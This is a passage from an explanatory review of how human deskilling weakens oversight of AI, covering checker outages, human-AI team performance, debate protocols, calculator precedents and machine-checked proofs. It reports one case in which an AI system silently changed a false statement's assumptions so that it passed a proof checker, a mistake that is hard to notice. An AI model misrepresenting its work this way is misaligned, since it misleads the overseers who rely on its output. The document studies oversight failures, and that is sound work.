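Over a long simulated history that includes outages, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During outages alone, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other organisation. Even with the loss of unaided skill, its oversight is better on average, but it is much worse when the checker is down. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much damage a missed error can do during an outage and whether the organisation can stop work until the checker is back.

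Protection against the worst case need not be expensive. If the organisation with the strongest checker had to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors in any outage, its costs would rise by about 15 percent but stay well below those of an organisation with the intermediate checker. But many organisations don't bear all the harm their errors cause. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23 percent of errors when an outage starts, instead of 50 percent.

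The value of skill depends on the pattern of outages as well as their total length. Suppose the intermediate checker is down 20 percent of the time. If outages come at random, a first unit of skill has a long-run value of 2.46 in the model's cost units. If working spells and outages both tend to last, its value is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once an outage has begun. An organisation whose tools almost never fail therefore has the least reason to build skill during the long periods when it could do so.

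Gan and Gan name three findings that would count against their account: that reviewers keep their skill despite practising less, that training maintains it at modest cost, or that the human and automated checks make the same errors. The randomised rollout described earlier could reveal the first two, and scoring reviewers and the automated checker on the same cases could reveal the third.

### Whether people and AI oversee better together

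One reply to the fourth premise is that a less skilled person with a good AI can catch more errors than a skilled person alone. Research on joint decisions partly supports this. Margondai and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

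The combination of person and AI beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The GPQA example shows the same pattern. This pattern suggests that declining skill could matter more in a team than it does alone, because it can turn a person's contribution from positive to negative.

That inference goes somewhat beyond the data. The meta-analysis compared different experiments and didn't follow people whose skill declined. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate current AI, and results varied widely. They also measured the quality of final decisions, but an overseer can be worth having for catching a few serious errors, even if this barely changes average decision quality.

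People can also oversee AI badly when their skills are intact. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. They also cite Green's review of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely could not do what the policies required. If oversight was already ineffective, deskilling can do less further damage to it.

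One way to help weaker judges is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the more convincing one. Margondai and colleagues report that debate raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that the gains were smaller or absent in other settings. Debaters can tell a judge what a missing document says, but it is less clear that they can help a judge who no longer knows how to evaluate the argument.

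Researchers could test this for a particular job by planting errors in sample work and comparing how many of the same errors the AI catches alone, how many skilled and less skilled reviewers catch alone, and how many each group catches with the AI. If both groups do equally well with the AI, and better than the AI alone, then lost skill doesn't matter for those errors while the AI is available. If only the skilled reviewers improve on the AI's results, then lost skill does matter for those errors.

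### The argument from earlier technologies

People have lost skills to machines many times without becoming generally less capable. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* mentions archers, scribes and copyists, though it adds that factory automation often left workers with fewer jobs and lower pay. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Another meta-analysis, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This evidence is weaker because people whose minds are failing may give up technology. But a study of satellite navigation found that habitual users had worse spatial memory, and that their memory declined more steeply over three years.

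This record is good evidence against the idea that handing work to machines makes people generally less intelligent, but it is much less informative about oversight. Muskets didn't need to be checked by people skilled in archery, and calculators are so reliable that people seldom need to check their arithmetic. Losing a skill is harmless if no one needs it any more, but lawmakers and companies expect people to keep catching AI's errors.

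Osano argues that calculators were safe because pupils learned the basics first, and because a calculator could do only a narrow part of mathematics, so pupils still had to learn the rest. AI can attempt every part, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar contrast between search engines, which return results for the user to evaluate, and agents, which ask for permission to act. These differences are a reason to expect worse effects from AI, but they don't prove that the effects will be worse, since schools could still teach the basics first.

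The calculator studies measured whether pupils could do mathematics, whereas oversight requires noticing wrong answers. Researchers could test this by giving people a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes and comparing those who learned to calculate by hand with those who didn't. Repeating the experiment with an AI system would show whether its errors are harder to notice. If people who never learned to do the work by hand caught as many of the AI's errors as of the calculator's, the reassuring precedent from calculators would extend to AI.

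### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is a more radical substitute for human checking of software. Someone states precisely what a program must do and writes a mathematical proof that it does so, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A nonsensical proof from the AI does no harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

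Formally verifying a single program used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. No team of people could review that much code, but they don't have to, because a proof checker can check it automatically. For the properties it covers, a proof is far stronger than human review, since it applies to every permitted input and does not depend on anyone's attention.

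The properties are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and use a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but a program can do that and still produce wrong results, such as a payment to the wrong customer.

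So someone must still judge whether the right property was proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof checker can't tell whether the mathematical description matches the real program or whether the stated property is what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus have an interest in the answer because their company sells verification services, but their examples are persuasive. In one, researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual database.

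Another example starts with the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. When an AI system translated the statement into a form that computers can check, it specified that x must be a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus report that the systems best at translating correct statements were also the most prone to silently altering wrong ones like this. That fits the worry about relative decline, since the better systems made mistakes that were harder to notice.

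Anthropic's proofs largely avoid the first problem because they concern the compiled code itself. The second problem is also small for them, since "does not crash" is easy to state and almost always desirable. Formal verification can therefore replace human checking most fully where the requirement is simple and universal. It helps less where the requirement depends on what a customer, patient or court needs. Much of the work discussed here, such as reading scans or reviewing contracts, also lacks the precise specification that a proof requires.

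Where proofs do take over, people review specifications instead of code. To help find out whether they can do this well without writing code themselves, researchers could plant faults in specifications, such as a missing requirement or an impossible assumption, and attach a valid proof to each specification. They could test two groups of reviewers who program by hand, then test both again after one group has stopped. If the groups remained equally good at finding the faults, programming practice would no longer be necessary for this part of oversight.
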